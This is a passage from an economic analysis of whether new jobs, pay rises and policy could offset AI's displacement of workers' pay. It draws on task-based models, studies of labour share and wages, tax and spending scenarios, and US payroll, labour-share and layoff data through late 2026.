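| 50% | 100% | 7.2% |

The required pay rise grows faster than the loss because fewer workers remain to make up the lost pay. The rises must also come on top of inflation for total pay to keep its purchasing power. Hourly pay rose by less than prices in the year to November, so even the 1.1% annual rise in the middle row would be a clear change from the present.

In practice, an offset would combine new jobs and pay rises. Suppose AI replaces $1 trillion of the $16.5 trillion in US compensation, and the 10 million people affected all find jobs that cost employers $60,000 a year each. The new jobs restore $600 billion, which brings total pay to $16.1 trillion. A 2.5% pay rise for everyone would make up the other $400 billion.

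### Displacement, productivity and new tasks

Economists use models to study whether jobs or pay would recover, and most recent ones build on work by Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo. Acemoglu and Restrepo treat production as a list of tasks, each done by people or machines. Automation moves tasks from people to machines (the displacement effect). It also makes production cheaper, so firms produce more and need more people for the remaining tasks (the productivity effect). Over time, firms also create new tasks that people do better than machines (the reinstatement effect).

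A simplified version puts numbers on this. Suppose output consists of 100 tasks, buyers spend the same amount on each, and people do 60 of them. Labour then receives 60% of output:

total pay = output × share of tasks done by people

If AI takes over six of the 60 tasks, labour's share falls to 54%. Total pay then stays the same only if output rises by 11.1% (60 ÷ 54 = 1.111), the same figure the pay-rise formula gives when 10% of pay is lost. If new tasks bring labour's share back to 57%, output needs to rise by only 5.3%. If they bring it back to 60%, any growth in output raises total pay.

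The productivity effect can be small. In the example, the six tasks account for 6% of costs. An AI system that does them for a quarter less than people did lowers total costs by only about 1.5%, far less than workers would need to offset the loss. Acemoglu and Restrepo call this "so-so" automation. It is good enough to replace people but hardly better than they were, so it adds little output that could go toward raising the remaining workers' pay.

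Over the long run, few things matter more to total pay than the strength of the reinstatement effect, the creation of new tasks for workers. In *Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* (2026), labour's share of income dips while firms adopt AI, then settles at about 40% if no new tasks appear, or about 60% if new tasks fully balance the automated ones. The economy would have to be 50% larger for workers to earn as much in total at a 40% share as at a 60% share. The simulation assumes that new tasks are as productive as the ones AI took over, so they move income from owners to workers without raising output much. It doesn't predict how many new tasks there will be.

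### How wages can rise while labour's share falls

Labour's share can fall without making the average worker poorer, because the average hourly wage is that share multiplied by output per hour. If workers receive 60% of the $100 they produce in an hour, they earn $60. If automation raises output to $120 and cuts their share to 55%, they earn $66. If output rises only to $105 and their share falls to 55%, they earn $57.75.

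Autor and Kausik (2026), in *Resolving the automation paradox*, look for the level of labour's share at which wages are highest. They prove that, under certain conditions, it depends only on the amount of capital per hour of work. When the actual share is higher, more automation raises the average wage. Using data from 1954 to 2019, they estimate that the US share is well above that level. They also estimate that a 1% fall in labour's share (from 60% to 59.4%, say) goes with a 2.4% rise in wages, and that the falling share accounts for about 16% of US wage growth over the period. They reach the same conclusion, with less data, for eleven other rich countries.

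The result depends on competitive markets and constant returns to scale, meaning that doubling labour and capital doubles output. Autor and Kausik also say that if labour's share falls because firms use market power to hold down pay or raise prices, wages should fall with it. The 2.4% figure looks less certain than its narrow margin of error suggests, because their formula uses the logarithm of capital per hour in dollars, and measuring capital in thousands of dollars would change the estimate. Labour's share also drifted down slowly over those decades, so the data provide little evidence about a fall of ten points in a few years.

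A model by an economist at Université Laval gets a similar result by another route. Wabenga Yango (2026), in *Automation and Aging in General Equilibrium*, treats AI as a separate kind of capital and asks how easily it can take labour's place. The measure is the elasticity of substitution: roughly, how many per cent more AI firms use relative to labour when AI becomes 1% cheaper relative to wages. In his main case it is 2, and 10% more AI capital has these effects:

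output per worker: +1.38%

labour's share: −1.03%

wage: 1.38% − 1.03% = +0.35%

Labour's share falls whenever the elasticity is above 1, but wages fall only when it is above about 3. Between those values, workers earn more but receive a smaller share of total income. The upper value ranges from roughly 2.4 to 3.6, depending on how easily firms can use buildings and ordinary machines in place of labour and AI together.

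Wabenga Yango considers values above 3 implausible on existing evidence, but that evidence probably reflects older software and robots more than AI agents that complete whole assignments. An agent that can do a job unaided is close to a perfect substitute for the person who did it, and in that extreme case wages fall in his model too.

Both papers are about pay per hour. Wabenga Yango's 0.35% figure is for a fixed number of hours, and Autor and Kausik compare economies with the same capital per hour. If the average wage rose by 0.35% while paid hours fell by 1%, total pay would be about 0.65% lower.

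A higher average wage does not mean that everyone earns more. *The Economic Benefits and Costs of AI* (Jackson and Kanik, 2026) divides workers into those AI can replace, such as translators and customer service staff, those who build AI, and those it helps without replacing, such as doctors and teachers. In its model, pay rises faster than GDP for the builders as AI improves, and in line with GDP for doctors and teachers. Pay falls for the workers AI can replace, because they have to compete with AI on price. Nobody in the model stays unemployed, so the number of jobs recovers fully even though the replaceable workers are worse off.

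Output grows in this model, so there is enough money to compensate replaceable workers. Jackson and Kanik calculate the tax on AI builders that this would require. If the aim is only to maintain those workers' living standards, the tax rate rises at first and then falls, because a smaller share of a growing income becomes enough. If the workers are to share equally in the gains, the rate has to keep rising. When one company controls AI, a tax on its profits can't cover the compensation in the early years because the profits are too small. These results assume that people work as much as before, whatever the tax rate.

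No existing programme in the United States would offset this loss. Unemployment insurance supports people while they look for similar work, and Equitable Growth's *Why Unemployment Insurance Alone Is Not Enough in the AI Era* notes that the programme was not designed for large structural changes in the economy.

### What is known about job creation

The World Economic Forum's *Future of Jobs Report 2025* contains the most quoted forecast, which is that 170 million jobs will be created worldwide by 2030 and 92 million displaced, a net gain of 78 million. The forecast is based on a survey of 1,043 employers with a combined 14.1 million staff. Companies said which roles they expected to grow or shrink, and the World Economic Forum applied the average expected percentage changes to ILO counts of employees in each occupation. The survey ran from May to September 2024, before most companies had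 tried AI agents.

The sample covers firms with 500 or more employees and leaves out small businesses and informal work, where most of the world's workers earn a living. It includes enough answers for occupations that employ 1.18 billion of the world's 2.76 billion employees.

The forecast also includes the effects of causes other than AI. For example, the World Economic Forum lists ageing populations and slower growth among the reasons for the decline in clerical work. According to the newsletter article *AI to Create 11M Jobs by 2030*, the survey implies that AI alone will create 11 million jobs and displace 9 million.

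The forecast contains no pay figures, but the offset formula shows what the new jobs would have to pay:

all causes: 92 million ÷ 170 million ≈ 54% of the pay of the displaced jobs

AI alone: 9 million ÷ 11 million ≈ 82%

The all-causes forecast is therefore compatible with a large rise or fall in total pay. Care workers, delivery drivers and farmworkers are among the roles expected to grow, and accountants and executive secretaries among those expected to shrink. Even so, the new jobs need to pay only 54% as much as the lost ones on average to offset the loss, and they could well do so. The AI-only forecast leaves much less room for the new jobs to pay less than the old ones.

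The best evidence that new work appears is historical. A 2024 study by David Autor and colleagues traced job titles in US records from 1940 onwards and found that most people now work in specialties that did not exist in 1940. Until about 1980, much of the new work was middle-paid factory and office work. Since then it has been mostly well-paid professional work and, to a lesser extent, low-paid services. *The AI Layoff Trap* (Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas, 2026) cites the study's finding that since about 1980 workers have lost tasks to machines faster than before, and that new kinds of work have sometimes appeared too slowly to make up for it.

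A study spanning nearly eighty years, from 1940 to 2018, can show that new specialties eventually employed most people, but a bookkeeper who lost her job in 1985 may never have worked in one of them. In its scenario, CitriniResearch also argues that AI differs from earlier technology because it gets better at the new tasks too. That is a fair objection to relying on the historical record, though it assumes that AI will soon do nearly everything well, including work for which customers want a person.

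Building data centres creates jobs now, but not many compared with the sums involved. In 2025 McKinsey put worldwide spending on data centres at $6.7 trillion by 2030. If about $600 billion of that pays for labour, the share is 9%. Spread over six years:

$600 billion ÷ 6 = $100 billion a year

$100 billion ÷ $103,600 per job ≈ 965,000 jobs

That is less than 2% of the $5.3 trillion of pay that AI might have to replace each year to earn $1.6 trillion at a capture share of 0.30. The rest of the construction money also pays people, such as those who make chips and transformers, but many of them work in Asia. Construction jobs also end when the building is finished, while the software running in it keeps doing the work.

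### Where the replaced dollar goes

When an employer stops paying a worker, the money goes somewhere else. CitriniResearch describes a company that spent $100 million a year on employees and $5 million on AI, and now spends $70 million and $20 million. Half of the $30 million cut from pay goes to AI companies. The company can use the other $15 million to increase its profit, cut its prices, or raise the pay of its remaining staff.

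The effect on total spending depends on what the recipients do with the money. Suppose the displaced workers spent $90 of every $100 they earned. The table compares that with what others might spend out of the same $100. The percentages are invented, and the calculations ignore taxes, unemployment benefits and any new jobs.

| Where $100 of replaced pay goes | Spent in the US | Change in spending |
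|---|---|---|
| Profits, mostly saved by shareholders | $40 | −$50 |
| AI companies, which buy some chips abroad | $70 | −$20 |
| Lower prices, so customers buy other things | $90 | $0 |
| Higher pay for other workers | $90 | $0 |
| Half to AI companies, half to profits | $55 | −$35 |

Competition helps protect spending by turning profits into lower prices. AI companies currently spend far more than they earn. Five large technology companies plan to invest about $755 billion this year, while Anthropic and OpenAI sell AI at a rate of around $108 billion a year. For now, AI probably adds to total spending. In *Too Many Thoughts on AI-Driven Spending and the U.S. Macroeconomy*, Bivens thinks that unemployment would be under upward pressure without this investment, and that the investment could reverse quickly.

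### The spending-collapse dispute

On 22 February 2026, CitriniResearch published a scenario written as a memo from June 2028, in which unemployment is at 10.2% and the S&P 500 is down 38% from its peak. In it, companies lay off office workers and buy AI with the savings. The workers spend less, so companies that sell to consumers lose revenue, and they cut costs by buying still more AI. The essay calls the result "Ghost GDP", meaning output that statisticians count but that never reaches households. CitriniResearch says that parts of the scenario won't happen.

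Within days, the trading firm Citadel Securities published a rebuttal by its strategist Frank Flight (Fortune, 2026). Flight argues from the accounting identity that total output, income and spending are equal. If AI makes GDP grow, the sum of consumption, investment, government purchases and net exports must grow by the same amount.

A good answer to the idea of ghost GDP is that output can't keep growing while spending keeps shrinking. Goods that nobody buys pile up as inventory, firms soon stop making them, and GDP falls.

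But the identity also holds in a recession, when output, income and spending all fall together, so it doesn't show that spending will be high enough to keep people employed. CitriniResearch's scenario has GDP shrinking by 2027, which is consistent with the identity, though the phrase "ghost GDP" is not.

The scenario's numbers allow a rough test. Labour's share of GDP falls from 56% to 46%, which at today's GDI of about $31.5 trillion is a shift of $3.15 trillion a year. With the invented spending rates above, the effect before any knock-on losses would be:

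all to profits: $3.15 trillion × 50% ≈ $1.6 trillion, or 5% of the economy

half to AI companies, half to profits: $3.15 trillion × 35% ≈ $1.1 trillion, or 3.5%

all to lower prices: no fall

A severe slump is possible if the shift is very large, happens within a couple of years, and sends most of the money to people who don't spend or invest it. The last condition is hard to meet in the essay's scenario. Shopping agents force down the price of insurance, travel and deliveries, which would leave customers with more to spend on other things, and technology companies keep investing $150 billion to $200 billion a quarter.

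The scenario's early dates have also proved wrong. It put US job openings below 5.5 million in October 2026, with vacancies in finance and consulting collapsing. The actual figure was 7.7 million, and finance and professional services led the openings. A slower version of the scenario could still happen.

Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas explain why companies might keep cutting jobs even if all of them could see a slump coming. Suppose a job costs $100,000 a year and AI can do it for $30,000, so the employer saves $70,000. The displaced worker gets back 30% of the lost pay through a new job or benefits, and would have spent half of the remaining $70,000 on the products of that industry:

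lost sales for the industry: 50% × 70% × $100,000 = $35,000

If ten equal firms compete, each loses $3,500 of those sales. The employer that automates gains $66,500, before the cost of reorganising, while the whole industry gains only $35,000. In the model, each firm therefore automates more than is best for the firms together, and in a very competitive market with these numbers it automates twice as much. A monopolist would not automate too much, because it would bear the whole loss of sales. The only remedy that works in the model is a tax on each automated task equal to the sales that other firms lose.

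The size of this effect depends on where the money goes. The basic model assumes that owners spend nothing on the industry's products. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas find that if owners do spend some money there, the effect shrinks but remains. It disappears if displaced workers recover all their lost income. The model also covers only one industry, so it leaves out much of what Flight's argument relies on, the idea that money not spent in one place can pay for goods or investment in another.

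### Whether policy can keep spending up

The Economic Policy Institute, a US think tank focused on workers' interests, argues that technology need not cause mass unemployment because governments can control total demand. Unemployment rises when households, businesses and governments together spend less than the economy could produce with nearly everyone at work. A hotel with rooms and staff for 50 groups of guests that receives only 45 has more staff than it needs. If this happens across the economy, the central bank can cut interest rates to raise spending, and Congress can cut taxes or spend more.

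The institute cites past recessions as evidence. In the five before the pandemic, growth in actual output fell by an average of 4.6 percentage points at the onset, while growth in potential output slowed by only 0.4 points. The recessions therefore came from lost demand rather than from a sudden rise in what workers could produce. Unemployment fell from 6.7% in December 2020 to below 4% a year later, after two large spending packages.

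This record is strong evidence that governments can undo a fall in spending. It is weaker evidence about AI, because potential output grew more slowly as each of those recessions hit, whereas AI could make it grow faster. The institute accepts that AI could be the exception. Extra demand also creates jobs only if employers still want people to do the extra work. If an insurer's claims software can handle twice as many claims at no extra cost, more customers won't bring back the claims staff, although they may create work for builders and nurses.

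According to Market Realist, Federal Reserve governor Lisa Cook said that higher unemployment during a productivity boom may not mean that the economy has spare capacity. In that case, she said, lower interest rates might raise prices without reducing unemployment. For example, displaced analysts can't quickly become electricians, so extra spending could push up electricians' pay while analysts stay out of work. Cook suggested that education and workforce programmes may be a better response.

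The Economic Policy Institute is more concerned about bargaining power. It argues that pay has lagged behind productivity since 1979 because of weaker unions, a low minimum wage and long periods of high unemployment. If that is right, workers who keep their jobs might not get the pay rises needed to offset the loss, even if AI makes them much more productive. Autor and Kausik's optimistic result would also be weaker, because it depends on competitive markets.

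### Tax receipts

Lost pay also reduces the tax revenue that would have to fund any public offset. Individual income taxes and payroll taxes supplied 84% of federal revenue in 2024, according to Price and Suresh's *Federal Revenue When AI Replaces Labor* (2026), a report for the research organisation RAND. The share that comes from pay is somewhat lower, because income tax also covers dividends and capital gains. The report simulates AI displacing either 10% of the workforce or all of it. If a few companies control AI, most of the replaced pay becomes profit, but corporate tax rates would have to roughly double to match the rates on labour. If AI is cheap and widely available, there is less profit to tax, and falling prices reduce receipts further. Even if displaced workers find jobs with similar pay, the temporary loss of revenue would be like that of a recession. By contrast, Axios' *Don't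 count on AI to fix America's deficit problem* (2026) reports an estimate by Yale's Budget Lab that rapid AI growth would add $216 billion to federal revenue in 2030, and that slow growth would change it little. ITIF's *AI Is Not Going to Reduce Labor's Share of Income* (2026), from a technology policy think tank, calls the threat to the tax base overstated because displaced workers are unlikely to stay out of work permanently. But a return to work restores the tax base only if the new jobs pay about as much, and the product manager whose pay fell from $180,000 to $45,000 now pays far less tax.

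## What payroll and income data show so far

US wages and salaries rose by $587 billion, or 4.7%, in 2025, after rising 5.6% in 2024. Had they grown as fast as in 2024, they would have risen by another $104 billion. AI could have caused all of that shortfall, but the figures would be the same if AI had no effect and employers hired fewer people for other reasons.

### How large a loss the wage total would reveal

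The annual figures on FRED, which predate BEA's update of September 2026, show how much growth varies in ordinary years.

| Year | Wages and salaries, $ billion | Rise, $ billion | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 10,307.9 | | |
| 2022 | 11,115.1 | 807.2 | 7.8% |
| 2023 | 11,724.0 | 608.9 | 5.5% |
| 2024 | 12,379.2 | 655.2 | 5.6% |
| 2025 | 12,966.7 | 587.5 | 4.7% |

At the 2025 average of $78,700 per job, the slowdown in 2025 equals the pay of about 1.3 million jobs. To stop wages from growing at all, AI would have had to remove the whole $587 billion:

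$587 billion ÷ $78,700 ≈ 7.5 million jobs

That is not far below the 8.7 million jobs employers cut in the recession around 2008, and it leaves out any new jobs or pay rises that might offset the loss.

Total wages can rise even in a year of mass layoffs. US employers cut about 22 million jobs in March and April 2020, yet total wages for the year were $9,472 billion, 1.5% more than in 2019, according to an older set of figures on FRED. Many of those who lost their jobs were low-paid, and many returned to work within months.

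Revisions add to the uncertainty. In May 2024, BEA put wages for 2023 at $11,815.5 billion. By April 2026 it had lowered that figure by roughly $80 billion, after adjusting for a small difference in coverage between the two series. The revision cut estimated wage growth in 2023 from 6.1% to 5.5%, a change almost as large as the slowdown in 2025. BLS's corrections to the payroll count are smaller in dollars. BLS removed 266,000 jobs from its 2023 estimate, according to Neis, which is about $20 billion in wages at average pay.

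A reasonable threshold for detecting wage losses from AI is therefore about 1% of wages in a single year, or $136 billion, the pay of 1.7 million average jobs. Smaller losses are hard to tell from an ordinary slowdown or a data revision. If AI removed 5% of wages evenly over five years, each year's loss would be right at the threshold. After three years, AI would have lowered annual wages by around $400 billion, but by then economists would probably disagree about how fast wages would have grown without it.

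### The record lows

The labour share is better than the wage total for detecting AI's effect on pay, because inflation raises both pay and output and so mostly cancels out. Both main US measures of the labour share are at record lows.

The Bureau of Labor Statistics first estimated labour's share of nonfarm business output in the second quarter of 2026 at 52.9% (Nordqvist 2026, *U.S. businesses produced more per hour*), then lowered the estimate to 52.8%. In its latest release, on 8 December 2026, it put the third-quarter share at 52.7%, the lowest since the series began in 1947.

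BEA's measure, compensation as a share of GDI, was 49.6% in the third quarter. Main Street Independent notes that 2026 is on track to be the only year since 1929 with a share below half.

Dividing compensation by the share gives the income behind it, and so the value of one point:

$16.5 trillion ÷ 49.6% ≈ $33.2 trillion

1% × $33.2 trillion ≈ $330 billion a year

A percentage point of the BLS measure is worth less, about $250 billion, because the nonfarm business sector produces only 76% of GDP. Compensation would have to be about $130 billion higher to reach 50% of GDI. Two published copies of BEA's second-quarter compensation figure differ by $119 billion, so a large revision could lift compensation back to about half of GDI.

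Labour share figures from different releases are also hard to compare. Comparing BLS's two latest figures gives a fall of only 0.1 points between the second and third quarters, but the real fall was probably larger. The labour share equals the labour cost of a unit of output divided by its price. BLS reports that unit labour costs fell at an annual rate of 2.0%, or about 0.5% in the quarter. BEA reports that GDP grew at an annual rate of 6.2% before adjusting for inflation and 4.3% after, which implies that prices rose by about 0.45% in the quarter. Together, the lower costs and higher prices would reduce the share by half a point, so the second-quarter share was probably nearer 53.2% on current data.

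BEA's share has the opposite problem. It was 51.4% in the third quarter of 2025 according to data published that winter, which suggests a fall of 1.8 points in a year. That fall is probably too large, because it would require GDI to have grown by 8.3% while nonfarm output grew by 2.6% and consumer prices by 3.8%. BEA's September update very likely raised the income figures for 2025 as well. If GDI grew by about 6.5%, the share fell by 1.0 to 1.3 points.

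The BLS data point to a similar fall. In the year to the third quarter of 2026, output per hour rose by 2.4% and hourly compensation, after inflation, by 0.7%. That gap of 1.7 percentage points lowers a labor share of about 53% by 0.9 points, or slightly more if business prices rose faster than consumer prices. Hours worked rose by 0.2% over the same year, so the share fell because output per hour grew faster than hourly pay, not because total paid work shrank. AI could still have displaced some work, since hours might have grown faster without it.

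### Explanations older than generative AI

Most of the decline in the labour share came before OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. Federal Reserve governor Michael Barr said in November 2026 that the share stayed between 60% and 65% after the Second World War and began to fall in 2001, according to EconoTimes. In the chart in Phillips, the share peaks at 66.2% in late 1960 and is mostly between 54% and 57% from 2010 on. The latest reading of 52.7% is 13.5 points below the peak, but the share was already 9 to 12 points below it for most of the period since 2010.

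Barr cited three explanations for the decline from research: technology that reduces the demand for workers, industries dominated by fewer companies, and weaker bargaining power among workers. He said part of the decline also comes from changes in how statisticians divide income between labour and capital. AI could strengthen any of the three causes, but the trend began two decades earlier, so AI can't have started it.

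Wages alone follow the same pattern in the first years of generative AI. According to the Bureau of Economic Analysis' *Shares of gross domestic income*, they were 44.6% of GDI in 2020, 43.6% in 2021, and 42.8% in each year from 2022 to 2024. ChatGPT gained hundreds of millions of users during that period without any visible effect on this share.

The timing of the recent fall in workers' share of income is more consistent with an effect from AI. Barr said that the decline sped up after the pandemic and was particularly steep over the past year, when companies began using AI agents. *Workers' share of America's income is at a record low* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that Gregory Daco, chief economist at the consulting firm EY-Parthenon, doubts that AI is the cause. He argues that the productivity gains largely predate the AI boom and come from older automation, capital spending and companies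 holding back on hiring after a post-pandemic surge. He thinks firms kept most of the benefit as profit, and he put profit margins at a record 14.9% of GDP in the second quarter.

The long-run productivity figures mostly support Daco. BLS data show that output per hour has grown by 2.3% a year since late 2019, compared with 1.5% in the previous business cycle and an average of 2.2% since 1947. Growth has therefore returned to about its long-run average, and much of that recovery happened before companies used AI widely. In the third quarter of 2026, after Daco's comments, productivity grew at an annual rate of 4.9%, the fastest since 2020. But BLS had first estimated 3.6%, and growth over the whole year was 2.4%, so one strong quarter isn't yet evidence of an AI boom.

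### Profits that grow without replacing anyone

AI could also lower the labour share without anyone losing a job. If a chip design company earns an extra $100 billion in profit and nobody's pay changes, GDI rises by $100 billion and compensation's share of GDI falls from 49.6% to about 49.45%.

Profits have grown fast enough to matter. BEA reports that corporate profits from current production rose by $384 billion in the second quarter of 2026 and $206 billion in the third, both at annual rates. Taking that $590 billion out of GDI shows its effect on the share:

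$16.5 trillion ÷ ($33.2 trillion − $0.6 trillion) ≈ 50.5%

If profits had stayed flat over those six months and pay had been the same, the share would have been 0.9 points higher. This slightly overstates the effect of rising profits, because profits normally grow with the economy. BLS reports that in corporations outside finance, profit per unit of output rose 18.7% over the year while labour cost per unit fell 0.8%.

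How much of this profit comes from AI is unclear. Spending on AI equipment raises GDP by less than its size suggests because companies import much of the equipment. An imported server adds to investment, but the same amount is subtracted as an import. Roytburg, citing data compiled by the economist Joseph Politano, puts net imports of large computers, the category that includes AI servers, at an annual rate of $450 billion, up from about $50 billion a year through 2023. The profits of US firms that design the chips or rent out computing do count toward GDP, and they go mostly to a small group of companies.

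The labour share can fall because employers replace workers, which ends those workers' pay, or because AI companies make larger profits, which can happen while pay stays the same or rises. A record-low share is therefore weak evidence of displacement unless paid hours, jobs or wages in the affected occupations also fall.

### The case that AI is already holding down pay

Phillips reports that some researchers think AI is already holding down workers' pay. They argue that this can happen without many layoffs, because an employer who could hand part of a job to software can offer a smaller raise. An employee who knows this may accept it, especially when few other companies are hiring.

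Private-sector wage growth slowed from 3.5% to 3.1% in the year to the second quarter of 2026, according to Hiring Lab, the research arm of the job site Indeed. After inflation, wages fell by 0.4%, the first fall since 2022. On the $10.5 trillion of private wages in 2025, the 0.4-point slowdown amounts to about $42 billion a year. That is the most AI could explain if growth would otherwise have held steady. Hiring Lab attributes part of the fall in real wages to higher energy prices after the conflict in Iran, which are unrelated to AI.

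BLS data show that real hourly compensation rose 0.7% over the year to the third quarter. The two results cover different periods, and BLS's measure also includes benefits, bonuses and gains from stock options. Option gains at AI companies could push up average compensation while ordinary raises shrink, so the rise doesn't refute the argument.

A stronger test is to compare pay growth in occupations exposed to AI with pay growth elsewhere. The best payroll study so far, by economists at Stanford University, found little difference in pay growth but did find an effect on jobs.

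### Young workers in exposed occupations

In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (2025), Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen used records from ADP, the largest US payroll processor, to follow millions of workers month by month until July 2025. They ranked occupations by exposure to AI, partly with scores from Eloundou and colleagues. From late 2022 to July 2025, employment in the most exposed occupations fell by 6% among workers aged 22 to 25 but rose by 6% to 9% among older workers.

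The best-known result is a 13% relative fall in employment for the youngest workers in the most exposed jobs. It comes from comparing exposed and less exposed jobs within the same company at the same time, which removes the effect of anything that hits the whole company, such as weak sales or higher interest rates. Because the fall is relative, the share of exposed jobs lost can be smaller than 13%. If employment in exposed jobs falls from 100 to 91 while employment in other jobs rises from 100 to 105, the relative fall is 13%, but employment in exposed jobs has fallen by only 9%.

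The result held when they left out technology firms and computer occupations, which answers the most obvious objection, that software companies had hired too many people during the pandemic. But if many companies moved junior work abroad at the same time, or more graduates than usual were competing for these jobs, a comparison within companies could still make AI look like the cause. The fall was concentrated in occupations where people use AI to do tasks for them rather than to help them learn or improve their work, as one would expect if AI were the cause.

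The effect on total pay is small even if AI caused all of it. Suppose 2 million people aged 22 to 25 would otherwise work in the most exposed occupations and earn $50,000 each, both invented round numbers:

2 million × 13% = 260,000 jobs

260,000 × $50,000 = $13 billion

That is 0.1% of wages, a tenth of the smallest loss detectable in the national total. The harm to those workers could still be serious, since people who can't get a first job in a field also miss the experience that leads to better-paid jobs.

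### The mix of occupations

The Budget Lab at Yale looked for a much broader effect in *Evaluating the Impact of AI on the Labor Market* (2025). Martha Gimbel and colleagues used the monthly household survey to measure how fast the mix of occupations was changing. Their index is the share of workers who would have to change occupation to restore an earlier mix. If clerks go from 40% of the workforce to 37% and nurses from 60% to 63%, the index is 3%.

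They then compared the 33 months after ChatGPT's release with the same stage in the spread of office computers and the internet. The mix of jobs changed by only about one percentage point more than it did in the internet's early years, and part of that change began before ChatGPT came out. The shares of workers in jobs with high, medium and low exposure to AI stayed roughly steady, and unemployed people did not increasingly come from exposed jobs.

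The Yale result doesn't contradict the Stanford result. A loss of 260,000 jobs is less than 0.2% of US employment, too little to show up reliably in an index based on a household survey. The index could also miss employers replacing young accountants with AI and hiring experienced ones to check the work, because the total number of accountants may not change. It would also miss AI that reduced every occupation by the same percentage. The Yale result is good evidence against large, uneven displacement by mid-2025, but not against small or hidden losses, and AI models have become much more capable since then.

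### Layoffs that employers attribute to AI

More recent evidence comes from Challenger, Gray & Christmas, a firm that helps laid-off workers find new jobs, which publishes a monthly count of the job cuts employers plan and the reasons they give. US employers had announced 692,510 cuts in 2026 by the end of November, 41% fewer than in the same months of 2025, according to Blumenfeld (2026), in *Challenger Report*. Human Resources Director's *AI job cuts near 21,000, the highest monthly total since May* (2026) reports that employers named AI as a reason for 142,393 of these cuts, or 21%. They named it for 54,694 cuts in the same months of 2025.

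Since 2023, when Challenger began tracking AI as a reason, the total has reached 214,218. It was 99,470 at the end of March 2026, about 3.5% of all cuts announced since 2023, and the share is now above 6%. At the average pay of $78,700 per job, the totals are:

| AI-cited cuts | Jobs | Annual wages | Share of the $13.6 trillion wage bill |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2026 | 20,992 | $1.7 billion | 0.01% |
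| January to November 2026 | 142,393 | $11.2 billion | 0.08% |
| Since 2023 | 214,218 | $16.9 billion | 0.12% |

Technology companies have announced the most cuts this year, and their staff earn more than average. Even if every one of these jobs paid twice the average, the cuts since 2023 would total about $34 billion in pay, or 0.25% of wages, which is less than half the size of BEA's revision to 2023 wages.

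The announcements overstate displacement. Challenger records the reasons employers give, and nobody checks them. A company with weak sales may prefer to tell investors that it is becoming more efficient with AI. Some companies also cut staff to pay for AI, which reduces the wage bill without AI doing any of the work. And some announced cuts never happen.

A single month's count of announced job cuts can include cuts planned over several years. Cuts attributed to AI jumped from 1,265 in October to 20,992 in November, when consumer products companies announced 16,807 cuts for all reasons. Procter & Gamble, a consumer products company based in Ohio, said that month that by 2030 it would employ 20% to 30% fewer people in product supply, partly because of AI. Ohio's total rose to 15,790, from 1,380 a year earlier, so this one plan may account for a large part of November's jump. Spread evenly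 through the end of 2030, the sector's 16,807 cuts would average fewer than 350 a month.

But the count also misses a lot. Challenger's total averages 63,000 cuts a month, about 4% of the 1.6 million layoffs and discharges that BLS recorded in September 2026. Most employers, especially small ones, never announce their layoffs. Applying the 21% AI share to all layoffs gives a generous upper limit:

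1.6 million × 21% × 12 months ≈ 4.0 million jobs a year

4.0 million × $78,700 ≈ $317 billion

The true number must be far lower. If AI had caused layoffs on that scale, the overall layoff rate should have risen, but it has held steady. Many layoffs also have nothing to do with AI, such as those that happen when a season or a construction project ends.

The announcements also leave out jobs that employers never fill, like the missing entry-level jobs in the Stanford study, and freelance contracts that run out, like those in Stevens's data. They don't count AI-related cuts that a company describes as restructuring.

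Announced hiring is a poor measure of how many new jobs might offset the cuts. Employers have announced plans to hire 678,188 people this year, nearly as many as they plan to cut, but about 487,400 of those jobs are seasonal, leaving roughly 191,000 that are not. Most companies also never announce their hiring, and employers hired 5.4 million people in September alone.
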